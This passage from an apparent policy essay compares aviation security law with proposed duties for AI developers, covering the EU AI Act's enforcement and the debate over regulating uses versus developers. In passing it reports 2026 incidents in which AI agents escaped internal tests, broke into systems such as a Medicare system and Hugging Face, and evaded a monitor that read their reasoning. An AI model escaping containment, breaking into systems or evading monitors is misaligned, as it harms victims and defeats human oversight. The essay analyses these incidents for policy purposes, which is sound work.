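The hijacking convention applies once someone has seized a plane, and it covers that person's actions. Annex 17 applies every day, so an airport that leaves a gate unguarded breaches its security programme even if no hijacker uses the gate. The annex is also easier to update. ICAO's council can adopt a new standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states register disapproval. A state that cannot comply must notify ICAO. ICAO has audited its members' security since 2002, whereas the hijacking convention has no inspectors.

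Most of these duties have an equivalent for AI developers, at least on paper:

| Aviation security | Equivalent for AI | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Written security programme | Published safety plan | California and New York; planned in Australia |
| Guarded areas of an airport | Sealed test environments and protection of the model from theft | Security controls planned in Australia |
| Screening before boarding | Testing models before release and blocking dangerous actions | EU duty to evaluate the most capable models |
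| Audits | Access for outside evaluators | Planned in Australia |
| Reports of attacks | Reports of incidents | California and New York; planned in Australia |

The Australian duties would apply to "frontier AI companies", which the government defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). That definition would be far too vague for a criminal offence, but a regulator could decide doubtful cases in advance. The duties are planned for companies that want to operate in Australia, yet an agent from a developer with no business there could still break into an Australian system. Aviation has international standards because national rules leave this kind of gap.

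Screening is the least developed of these equivalents. Security staff know what a gun looks like on a scanner, but researchers are still learning how to recognize a dangerous model. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of the behaviour in the Mythos 5 incident. When it ran several monitoring programs on the record of that incident, its new live monitors caught the behaviour. Another program, which read the model's written reasoning, missed it because it concluded from that text that nothing was real. Either type of program would have satisfied a law that only required "monitoring". Anthropic has since brought in METR, an independent evaluation organization, to investigate, but it did so voluntarily, and no law gave METR that access.

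### The EU's first use of its powers

The EU is further ahead with enforcement. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

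The first known uses of these powers concern the agent incidents. In October 2026 The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. No fine had followed by that date.

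The Commission does not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in, because the rules concern whether the company managed its risks properly. The companies may have another defence, since some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exclusion puts tests before release beyond the Commission's reach. But article 55 of the act requires developers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. The Commission can argue that this duty would mean little if it began only at release. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules for developers would not cover the incidents to which they were first applied.

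### Regulating uses or developers

People have long disputed whether developers should have such duties at all. Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that governments should punish harmful uses and not regulate model-building. On this view, laws against fraud or discrimination already apply when the offender uses AI, and duties on developers most burden small companies that cannot afford large legal departments.

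Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a model asked for a persuasive email cannot detect whether the sender is marketing shoes or stealing passwords. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, for example in email filters.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should focus on the few large companies at the frontier of AI, not on individual models or uses. A company's risks come from everything it does, including how it tests and guards a model it has not released. After OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also drew attention to the period before a model's release. She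 wrote in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the hack exposed "a huge blind spot in AI policy".

The 2026 incidents are strong evidence against regulating uses alone. The Medicare agent and the four Claude models did their damage during research or testing, so a law on uses would have had no customer to punish. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026), an Australian science news service, warned that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way to shift responsibility away from the institutions involved. But the two sides are largely describing different harms, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds for fraud, because even a careful developer cannot tell what a customer will do with an ordinary email.

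Models that anyone can download are difficult for both. In July 2026, the same week that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, a coalition of technology companies called such models essential for competition, innovation and cybersecurity in a published letter. The newsletter *The Agents are Escaping* finds the two events contradictory, because someone will have to be liable when agents cause damage. If a hobbyist's downloaded agent breaks into a bank, the developer has no way to monitor it or switch it off, and the hobbyist may not have understood the risk. A duty to test the model before release would still apply to the developer, but after release the law can apply only to the person who runs it.

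### Whether the gaps count against specific offences

An offence that requires intention would miss the Medicare break-in whether it named a particular act or was a general crime of creating dangerous AI. A general crime without that requirement could punish engineers for accidents they had no way to foresee. Lawful acts whose harms add up and acts by governments would mostly escape a general definition too. These gaps therefore count against relying on criminal offences alone, much as Annex 17 exists because a treaty against hijacking does not physically secure aircraft.

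Unintended harm by agents exposes one weakness in the list. Lawmakers can name break-ins because they have already happened, but an agent may do something next year that nobody has thought to prohibit. A duty to contain agents during tests would not require lawmakers to predict what an escaped agent will do. It would also give courts a standard for the Australian offence, because a jury could compare the company's precautions with published rules instead of deciding for itself what was reasonable.
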